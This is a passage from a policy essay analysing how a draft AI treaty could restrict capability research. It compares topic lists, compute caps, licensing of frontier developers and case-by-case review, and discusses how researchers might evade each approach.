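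Scher proposes a softer check on new training runs, in which inspectors would accept methods that are either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. That would help the hospital if the inspectors could recognize irrelevance, but novelty is easier to recognize. In Scher's example, an automated code reviewer reports that "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research", without measuring the algorithm's effect.

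A whitelist can still miss important progress if it approves techniques one by one. The 2022 rule for dividing compute between network size and data saved a large amount of compute by using familiar networks and training procedures in new proportions. Inspectors who checked each component against a whitelist would have found nothing new. The draft's whitelist also applies only to training runs above its threshold. It can keep a new method out of large runs, but Article VIII covers the method's discovery.

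### Four ways around a list

The cases that follow are hypothetical. In each, people get general capability research past a list of forbidden topics, sometimes without meaning to.

The simplest way to exploit an exemption for applied work is to relabel the research. A company that wants a model to reason better over long documents registers a project in scientific discovery, in which the model will read chemistry papers, notice contradictions between them and plan experiments. This requires reading, calculating, programming and planning, and the team finds a training procedure that improves all four skills. Every experiment uses chemistry, so the team's reports truthfully describe chemistry work.

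The condition in paragraph 2 covers this case in principle, because the procedure advances general capabilities. But proving that would require testing the procedure on ordinary text, which the chemistry team has no reason to do and may not be allowed to do. Inspectors could run the test themselves, but they would then be doing the restricted research. The draft makes the problem worse by giving "scientific discovery" as an example of a specific application, since discovery draws on nearly every cognitive skill and AI research is itself a science.

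A method can also come from outside machine learning. Suppose a radar engineer needs to find the parts of a long signal that resemble one another. Comparing every point with every other takes n² comparisons for a signal of n points. The engineer finds an approximation that takes about n log₂ n and publishes it in a signal-processing journal. A standard transformer makes much the same comparisons when it relates all the words of a passage to one another. For a passage of 100,000 words, the approximation would cut the number of comparisons from 10 billion to about 1.7 million. The reduction in the whole model's computation would be smaller, since comparisons are only part of it, but it could be large for long documents.

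The radar paper is research in signal processing, not machine learning or another approach to AI, so Article VIII does not restrict it. The restricted step is putting the approximation into a language model, which might take an afternoon. A list that covered the discovery itself would have to include a good deal of signal processing, statistics and physics.

Splitting a project is different because each part can have a permitted topic and be useless by itself. For example, a mathematician proves that a certain family of matrices (grids of numbers) can approximate any other matrix of the same size. A group that writes weather software publishes a fast routine for multiplying matrices of that family. A medical team builds a scan-reading network whose weights have the same form. None of these results alone improves a language model, but a fourth person combines them to train one with a quarter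 of the usual compute.

The draft covers this case if the four planned it together, because Paragraph 4 forbids countries to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues had divided projects in mind, such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each country would be responsible for its part. This works if officials can identify the whole project and show that it is banned, but it does little about three separate papers whose authors don't know of one another.

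The remaining gap is that a list of forbidden topics can miss new paradigms. Suppose a law forbids research on neural networks and all the methods for training them. A small group then builds a system that writes thousands of short programs, keeps those that solve the most problems, and recombines them into the next generation. The system has no weights to adjust, so the law wouldn't cover it, however capable it became.

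Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop approaches that fall just outside the definition. Article VIII therefore extends to "other artificial intelligence paradigms", and the notes mention genetic algorithms like the one above, systems built from hand-written rules, and connectomics (the mapping of connections in brains). Terms used within machine learning can also become outdated. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AlphaGo, a leading system of 2016, does not fit neatly into today's division between pre-training, post-training and inference.

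### The price of broader wording

Covering other paradigms requires a definition of AI. The draft's definition includes any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and systems that act in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and that it should not apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. The earlier version restricted research into all computer AI paradigms beyond machine learning, whether or not they looked dangerous. Read literally, that could include work on a better route planner. The November draft would restrict another paradigm only if it seemed likely to lead to ASI, which would exempt the route planner but again require a forecast of where a paradigm will lead.

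The drafters also guard against loopholes with open-ended wording and a power to amend. Article VIII says that restricted research "includes" the four clauses, so a method can be restricted without appearing in any of them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can also change the boundary immediately, for thirty days. These provisions are sensible if the aim is to catch methods the list omits. But an amendment can't make people forget a published method, and researchers who have checked all four clauses still lack the certainty that their work is lawful, which was the main attraction of a list.

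When they released the draft, Scher and colleagues wrote that it "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities". They also hope that its effects outside AI will be negligible. The radar case suggests that this hope depends on leaving neighboring fields alone and accepting that some methods will come from them. The effects of the chip clauses look harder to contain, because manufacturers use some of the same processes to make chips for AI and for smartphones. Restricting improvements in those processes would probably also slow progress in phones.

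Broad restrictions also carry legal risks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper MIRI published in September 2025, covers the challenges that model licensing and the classification of research could face in U.S. courts, including free speech challenges under the First Amendment. Scher, writing in 2026, leaves the boundary of restricted research open and warns that even well-meaning officials could implement the restrictions badly and damage research that the treaty permits.

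The essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes defining a ban by what the technology might eventually do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) The essay argues that a law forbidding whatever could lead to human extinction cannot act in time, because nobody can prove a violation until the harm occurs. It adds that nuclear treaties worked better because they banned concrete precursors. It proposes setting clear thresholds and holding people liable for crossing them, whatever they intended.

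The draft partly follows this advice. It defines ASI by outcome but also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the training limits is trying to create ASI. Prosecutors would then need to prove only the size of the run, not what the finished model could do. Article VIII has no such presumption for research on training methods, so officials would still have to argue about how much closer a new method brings the world to ASI, which nobody has built yet.

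## Capping the compute an experiment may use

Under a compute ceiling, officials would judge an experiment only by how much compute it uses, regardless of its purpose. They wouldn't have to predict how much closer a method would bring the world to superintelligence, or decide whether a project belongs to chemistry or computer science.

Researchers could calculate before training whether a model would exceed the cap. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Researchers could not avoid the cap by calling a 10^23 FLOP run drug discovery or safety research, because the label does not change how much compute it uses. Students and small research groups who train modest models would never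 have to ask permission.

Numerical caps have a precedent in arms control. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often use them to prevent disputes over wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### Operations, hardware and time

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) considers two ways to cap compute. An operation cap limits the total number of operations researchers perform (FLOP), while a hardware cap limits the computing capacity of their chips, measured in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). A hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would allow five H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or 16 of the older A100s.

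Whether a cap applies to operations or hardware matters because some research needs many chips for a short time. A 2021 method for spreading the training of a very large model across many chips took a negligible number of operations to develop, but its developers tested it on hardware equal to about 485 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would have prevented that test, but a cap on operations would not have. However, a hardware cap still allows many operations over a long period. Eight H100s running at half their rated speed for a year perform more than 10^23 operations.

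The draft treaty limits both operations and hardware, but these limits apply to training runs, while Article VIII restricts research. The treaty requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, bans those above 10^24, and requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

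These FLOP thresholds apply to each run separately. Someone with 16 H100s could therefore complete 50 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year without seeking permission, for a total of almost 5 × 10^23. That is more than the published experiments behind any innovation in Barnett's study used. Barnett instead describes a budget for all the compute an actor uses in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. The same 16 chips would use that up in less than 18 hours. A monthly budget is much stricter, but the law would have to specify who gets one, for example whether a university with 200 research groups has one budget or 200.

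### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett's study is the best evidence on which research a compute ceiling would have stopped. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. Both were among the most capable open models when they were released. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the capacity of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

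The table shows Barnett's six categories. The last column, counted from Barnett's data, gives the number of innovations whose published experiments used less than 10^22 FLOP in total.

| Category | What it covers | Innovations | Under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Changes to the network's design | 8 | 5 |
| Data and tokenization | Processing and selecting text, and splitting it into tokens | 4 | 3 |
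| Efficiencies | Lower cost for each training step | 7 | 6 |
| Scaling laws | How to divide compute as models grow | 2 | 0 |
| Scaling training | Spreading a run across many chips | 9 | 8 |
| Training | Optimizers, objectives and other parts of the process | 6 | 2 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Barnett found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. In Barnett's data, 14 of the 36 fall below 10^20 FLOP, 18 below 10^21 and 24 below 10^22. All 36 fall below the treaty's ban at 10^24. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

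The hardware result is less certain. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 10 of the 13 without them used more than 10^22 FLOP. Those 10 probably did not run on small clusters, so the share of all 36 that a cap of eight H100s would have allowed may be well under half.

Experiments have also been getting bigger. Barnett found that total operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations with negligible FLOP. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain all of this growth. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10^22 FLOP. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those with non-negligible FLOP will use about 10^24 operations. Barnett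 thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

It's hard to tell from these trends how much compute the research needed, because researchers with plenty of chips tend to use them. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that need less compute to develop. Barnett's analysis doesn't model these responses, so a cap would probably be even less effective than the figures suggest.

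Barnett's most important omissions point the other way. The figures come from the papers that introduced each innovation, so they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed an innovation still helped in large models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give some idea of how much can go unpublished. Final training runs took only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. (These are shares of money, not of operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.)

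Barnett notes that the study also leaves out the earlier research each paper built on, methods that closed companies keep to themselves, and everything in post-training. Barnett adds that developers tend to cite their own work, as DeepSeek did for 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

The headline figure also counts every innovation equally, although the transformer and the 2022 rule for balancing network size and data account for most of the progress in the MIT reconstruction. The published experiments for the 2022 rule took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as those for the transformer. A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would have allowed the transformer but stopped the 2022 rule.

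### The transformer under the treaty's threshold

The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, 1/250 of the treaty's monitoring threshold for a single run, so researchers could have run all of them without telling an inspector.

They used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. The same operations would take about 42 minutes on the 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored, if the chips ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume. That would cost a few tens of dollars at most at the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

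The team presumably ran other, unpublished experiments. But even if these took ten times as much compute as the published ones, the total would be 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A ceiling low enough to restrict the published experiments, even counted as one project, would also restrict small academic work such as the billion-weight model described earlier, which needs 15 times as much compute.

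### Why ideas need large tests

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that finding out the transformer mattered took far more compute than inventing it. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and many of those look good at first. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working. In the same interview, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the company's researchers test ideas at small scale, try the successful ones at medium scale, and then include those that still work in larger experiments. Shazeer added that automation would not speed up the largest experiments. Scher cites the interview as evidence that developers need substantial compute to find the ideas worth using.

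Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-dependent methods, which mainly help large models, from compute-independent ones. Their findings suggest that a compute ceiling would hold back the most valuable ideas, because the compute-dependent methods they studied had the largest gains. They estimate gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others. The gains from compute-independent methods were much smaller, at about 1.7x each for rotary embeddings, which represent word order, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

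In small-scale tests, sparse attention had a gain of 0.52 in a model with about 50 million weights and 0.96 in one with about 110 million. A team limited to the smaller model would probably have dropped it. The same team would have overrated the compute-independent methods, because the combined gain of three of them fell from 3.5x in the smaller model to 1.8x in the larger. Two sizes are too few to show whether that gain would level off or keep shrinking.

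This is good evidence that a ceiling would make methods harder to evaluate. But Sanderson and colleagues use "compute-dependent" to describe the scale at which a method becomes useful, not the scale at which it is discovered. Researchers may well first discover such methods in small experiments, as the transformer's inventors did.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that even proving an idea takes the largest computers. In November 2025 he told Patel that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, equal to perhaps two of today's, and that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two chips. His company has raised far less money than its largest rivals, which gives him a commercial reason to believe this. But he also agreed with Patel that the transformer caught on because people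 validated it with more and more compute.

### Splitting experiments and extrapolating

How much a compute ceiling hinders validation depends on how well small runs predict large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this by training models on 25 collections of text. When two collections were compared, the one that ranked higher at 150 million weights was also better at a billion weights about 80% of the time. A team limited to the smaller runs would therefore be wrong in about one comparison out of five, which is tolerable if it has many ideas to try.

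Other results are less encouraging. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million weights learned more from text repeated 36 times than 24 times, but 24 repetitions were clearly better for models with 80 million weights. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

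Some of these failures come from poor technique, which researchers can still improve under a ceiling. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that the best alternatives to AdamW, the standard one, lost some of their advantage as models grew, and were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. Qiu, Chen and colleagues then worked out how to adjust the settings of several optimizers as a model grows, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). Three of them stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but the advantage quickly disappeared if the settings were adjusted incorrectly. As researchers learn more rules of this kind, they will need fewer large runs to tell a good method from a bad one.

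How high the cap is set also matters. In the earlier example of an uncertain exponent, extrapolating from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP left the growth in the gain uncertain by a factor of two. From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the same uncertainty in the exponent has a much smaller effect, because the gain would grow about 2.5-fold or 3.2-fold. A team that can test freely up to the treaty's monitoring threshold therefore has a fairly short distance to extrapolate before it reaches the ban, provided that the curve keeps its shape.

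A team can collect the data for such a curve by splitting its work. Twenty runs of 5 × 10^21 FLOP add up to 10^23, but each is only half the monitoring threshold. These runs won't produce a large model, but they will show how performance changes with size and settings. The draft treaty partly guards against this by including large-scale searches for the best settings in its definition of a training run. But if the twenty runs took place over six months in three departments, officials would have to ask what the runs were for in order to decide whether they were one experiment, and a ceiling was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

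A compute ceiling is a good way to identify research that tests methods at scale, because nobody can train a large model without a large amount of compute, but it is a poor way to identify research that invents new methods. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP in 2017 would have delayed the proof that transformers keep improving as they grow, but anyone could still have read the transformer paper, and anyone with more compute and no ceiling could have supplied the proof. Scher and colleagues call their compute limit of 16 unmonitored H100s "plausibly sufficient" to stop AI from advancing, but only in combination with the research bans in Article VIII.

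## Restricting who may do the research

Only a few companies have enough compute to prove a new idea at the frontier. An actor rule restricts those companies' research, whatever its subject, and leaves everyone else's alone. It would probably require any company that trains frontier models to hold a license, which would set conditions on its research.

The companies are easy to identify. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Companies this large spend billions of dollars a year on compute and need records of which teams use it, so they could meet conditions that would be too burdensome for a university laboratory.

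A license also makes most relabeling pointless. Suppose the radar engineer who found a way to compare the parts of a signal with less computation had worked for OpenAI. Under a topic list, officials would have to decide whether the work was signal processing or machine learning, but a license covering all of OpenAI's work on making computation more efficient would apply either way. Researchers could tell whether the restriction applied to them from who employed them, without measuring a gain or forecasting where a method might lead.

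The content of research still matters at companies that do many things. Nearly all research at OpenAI or Anthropic serves general-purpose models, so a license could cover all of it. Google also does research on advertising, maps and protein structure. A license covering all of Google's research would restrict much harmless work, and one covering only efficiency research would need a definition of efficiency research.

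### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines developers by compute and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the risks of using models inside the company, which could include using them for research. But the law doesn't restrict which methods developers may invent or test.

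The compute threshold will cover less as methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the law came into force will take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A newcomer that reached that capability then would not count as a frontier developer. The revenue test doesn't help, because it applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. A licensing law would do better to cover any developer that meets a threshold for training compute, research spending or chips owned.

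The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. However, it expressly exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A White House framework described in MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) would also apply to models, giving federal officials up to 30 days to review certain frontier models before wider release.

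In December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a proposed bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. According to its summary, the bill would require independent safety testing before AI systems are "used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones. These requirements apply to systems rather than research. If "used" includes use inside the company, a developer couldn't use a new model for research until testing was finished. But a team could still discover a better training method, because there is nothing to test until someone builds a system with it.

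Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, comes closest to restricting research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh's newsletter post on the outline, *AI* (2026), puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

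This wait affects research only by keeping the company's staff from using the new model for 60 to 90 days. They can still look for better algorithms on their own or with the previous model, and they don't have to give up any research method. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave it without its best research tool about half the time.

A state could go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to add stricter rules in most areas. None of these laws and proposals yet requires a developer to get a license to research better methods.

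### What a license could require

The simplest condition would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research. Companies can already measure this. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

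Anthropic published a finer breakdown in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. From July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic mentions that such figures could be used to reserve compute for safety work and to limit the share that AI research agents may use.

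These figures cover one week and rest on Anthropic's own classification, but they suggest that a blunt limit on total research compute might be workable. Suppose a license cut a company's research compute to a third and the company protected all of its safety work. If safety had been 6% of the old total, it would be 18% of the new one, and the other research would have to shrink by about 71%. The license would have to define safety work, but not every other kind of research.

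How much such a limit would slow progress depends on how well researchers can make up for lost compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor (human or AI) and C is research compute. In this model, if labor stayed the same, halving the pace of progress would require cutting research compute by almost 80%. The exponents are assumptions. Tadepalli argues from the model that, after accounting for growth in research compute, AI assistance explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favors rules restricting research compute.

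*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a detailed version of the limit. A company would log every job on its chips, including the person responsible, the chip-hours, the code and the data. It would then classify each job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's invented example, the share of compute spent on improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and more compute goes to customers. By Tadepalli's formula, with labor and total compute unchanged, progress would slow to about 58% of its former pace.

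The classification brings back the problem that an actor rule was supposed to avoid. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard. A limit on all research compute would be easier to apply, but even the distinction between research and customer service leaves loopholes. For example, a company could test a new inference method on its customers and log the compute as customer service. Dean and Larsen therefore count customer conversations separately if a company later uses them for training.

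A percentage is also a weak limit for a growing company. If a company reduces research from 60% of its compute to 20% while its total compute triples, it uses as much compute for research as before. A license meant to hold research down would have to limit the total amount of compute used for it.

The license could also require internal approval. Before a team changed how the company trains or runs its models, a committee independent of the team would record the project's purpose, staff and expected compute, then approve or refuse it. This would at least leave a record of who decided what. The committee would still work for a company that profits from better methods, so the license would have to include instructions for its decisions. General instructions such as "refuse large efficiency gains" would have the same weaknesses as an effect test.

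Disclosure is the least restrictive condition, but publishing research plans would spread the methods a halt is meant to contain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of this conflict. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A license should therefore require full disclosure to an inspector and much less to the public.

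### Where past innovations came from

Barnett's list of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough test of how much research a license would have covered. The appendix classes 29 as industry work and 7 as academic, but doesn't name the companies. The table uses the author affiliations given in the original papers and assigns joint industry papers to the main company involved.

| Origin | Innovations | Example |
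|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 7 | The transformer |
| Meta | 6 | Llama 3 scaling laws |
| OpenAI | 1 | Training models to fill gaps in text |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, which avoids duplicate storage across chips |
| Nvidia | 3 | Splitting each layer of a network across chips |
| Other companies | 4 | Rotary embeddings |
| Universities | 7 | AdamW |

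A license limited to the five developers that Epoch AI tracks would have covered 14 of the 36, or 39%. Adding DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia would have raised this to 25. The remaining 11 came from universities and from companies that no frontier license would naturally cover, such as Zhuiyi Technology, the Chinese firm that developed rotary embeddings. A compute ceiling would not have covered most of these 11 either, since 10 of them used less than 10^22 FLOP in their published experiments.

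The count understates what a license could do in some ways. The transformer and the 2022 rule for balancing network size and data account for most of the progress in the MIT reconstruction, and both came from Google or DeepMind. A license would also cover the secret methods missing from Barnett's list. But self-citation probably inflates the numbers for Meta and DeepSeek.

The more serious difficulty is that the tally treats Google as a licensed company in 2017, when no language model had been trained with anywhere near 10^26 operations. A law that identified developers by the size of their past training runs would have left the transformer's inventors unlicensed. A test based on chips owned or research spending might have included them, but few people in 2017 would have had a reason to write such a test.

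### Spin-offs, partners and newcomers

A company could move restricted work to another organization. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, which covers subsidiaries that the developer controls. It would not cover five researchers who resign, found an independent company and sell their former employer the right to use their inventions. A license could extend to anyone who does research with a licensee's money or chips, or under a contract with it. The five researchers could still avoid this by raising money elsewhere and selling the method only once it was finished.

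They could also get the compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together did not account for most of it. Dean and Larsen list using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work among the loopholes that worry them most, and note that either can happen without explicit deception.

Academic partnerships blur the boundary even when nobody is trying to evade it. Two of the innovations that Barnett classes as industry work had first authors at universities. One, by researchers at the University of Washington, Meta and elsewhere, runs large models with 8-bit numbers. The other, by researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Microsoft, moves part of the training work from AI chips to ordinary processors. If a license covered everyone who worked on a joint project, students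 would need permission because of their coauthors, but if it covered only the company's employees, the students could finish the work alone.

Newcomers are harder to cover, as DeepSeek shows. By May 2024, when it was far less prominent than the American developers, it had published two of its five innovations on Barnett's list. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Even the largest Llama 3 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was below the threshold, so neither model in Barnett's study would have made its developer a frontier developer under SB 53.

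A threshold of 10^24 would have included both, but the license would then cover many more companies, making supervision less simple. DeepSeek could also have published its earlier methods before it first crossed the threshold.

### Whether outsiders' ideas matter before adoption

Supporters of an actor rule can reply that an outsider's idea does little until a large developer adopts it. Rotary embeddings, introduced in a paper from Zhuiyi Technology, did not improve any frontier model until developers used them. Since showing that an idea works at scale often takes far more compute than inventing it, a license could forbid large developers to test or adopt new methods from any source while leaving universities free to publish.

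This reply works as long as every company able to use the idea has a license. Five of Barnett's innovations appear in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and three of those came from outside the large developers: rotary embeddings, AdamW and byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens). If a license had stopped Meta from adopting them, DeepSeek could still have read the papers. As methods improve, developers also need less compute to use the next published idea, so more of them can adopt it.

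A ban on adoption would also require inspectors to recognize a new method in a licensee's code. Inspecting only a handful of companies would be much easier than following every university and startup. But the inspectors would still have to decide, as they would with a whitelist, whether a change to a training recipe was a new method or an ordinary adjustment.

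## Judging research case by case after disclosure

Case-by-case review postpones the decision until the research exists, so inspectors can read the code when they judge whether a method is new or an ordinary adjustment. Legislators who write a definition have to draw the same line years earlier, for methods that nobody has invented yet.

The argument for waiting is that nobody knows today which methods will matter. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's assessment of the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance by showing an obvious link to that risk. It could ask whether any model reasoned in "neuralese" (internal numbers instead of readable words) because it already worried about that, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer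 might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. Once METR could discuss the answers with more people, many new considerations came up.

A definition written in advance has the same limitation, because its drafters can restrict only what they have already imagined. Cotra argues that if outsiders could see all the research, there would be "far less burden to perfectly specify every edge case". A rule could state a broad principle, such as not making a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and informed outsiders could object as soon as a company violated its spirit. Cotra expects the best critics to be researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a reason to speak up.

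The argument for judging research case by case after disclosure is most convincing for practices that specialists can recognize in the code, such as neuralese. But specialists who read the same code may still disagree about whether a method will give a 2x or 20x gain at large scale, and they would have to do the large run to find out.

### Open research under Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, which its six authors call Plan A. Under Plan A, governments and the public could see nearly all AI research.

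A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains how this would work. Companies would do their training and experiments in research data centers, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure all activity was recorded. Anyone could request the code, the prompts or the models' written reasoning, and whatever left the data center would enter a public database. No one could read the weights or certain training data and settings. To keep the weights from leaking, the data centers would send out only about a megabyte per second. The code for a new training method would get through in seconds, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 11 days, even using the whole channel.

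Anyone could also rent compute in these data centers and run experiments with the same access as the companies' researchers. If the two specialists could afford the compute, they could then settle their disagreement by running experiments.

In a passage of the plan that Cotra quotes, governments would discuss any research that one of them objected to, and might then agree to prohibit it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what those companies were doing, and there would be no single global regulator.

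Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the United States and China would have to agree, for example, on which capabilities are too dangerous, whether to allow a network design that learns from less data but is also easier to interpret, and whether a line of safety research is worth the capability it might add. An effect test wouldn't allow for such trade-offs. It would restrict the new network because the design learns from less data, however easy it was to interpret.

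Plan A mainly restricts the use of a method, not its discovery. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that companies may research new algorithms if they make them public, and the participating governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to implement. But the transparency plan's main protection against leaks is to prevent companies from developing new algorithmic secrets. This would require governments to ban a line of research before it produced results. A ban on research into neuralese, for instance, would be an entry on a topic list, although its drafters might have seen some early experiments. In practice, case-by-case review could gradually produce a topic list whose entries are based on better information.

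### The treaty's Research Controls division

The draft treaty begins with the list of topics in Article VIII and adds a Research Controls division to interpret and change it. Under paragraph 3, the division classifies all restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Countries must monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review, and must prevent prohibited research. Under paragraph 5, every member country sends a representative to the division, which answers questions from researchers, organizations and governments about what the restrictions cover. The division can also change what counts as restricted and move research between the two categories.

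Suppose a university group wants to test a new optimizer on small models. The division could reply that the work is unrestricted, may proceed under monitoring, or must not begin. If the small runs showed an advantage that grew with scale, the division could reclassify the work as prohibited before anyone tried a large run. A list of forbidden topics doesn't offer the option of monitoring. However, paragraph 3 gives no criterion for choosing between controlled and prohibited, so the division would have to develop its own.

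Lasting changes also need political approval. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval. For non-urgent changes, paragraph 5 refers to a procedure in Article III, but the articles listed in that procedure do not include Article VIII, presumably by mistake.

Scher and colleagues model the division on the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about exactly what counts as a nuclear secret. Someone has to make these decisions because private researchers can create nuclear secrets by accident. The same could happen in AI, so Article IX requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

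### Reviewing plans and papers

Scher describes two more checks for organizations and researchers whose permitted work comes close to restricted research. With pre-registration, they would submit their plans before starting. With pre-publication review, they would submit their results before publishing.

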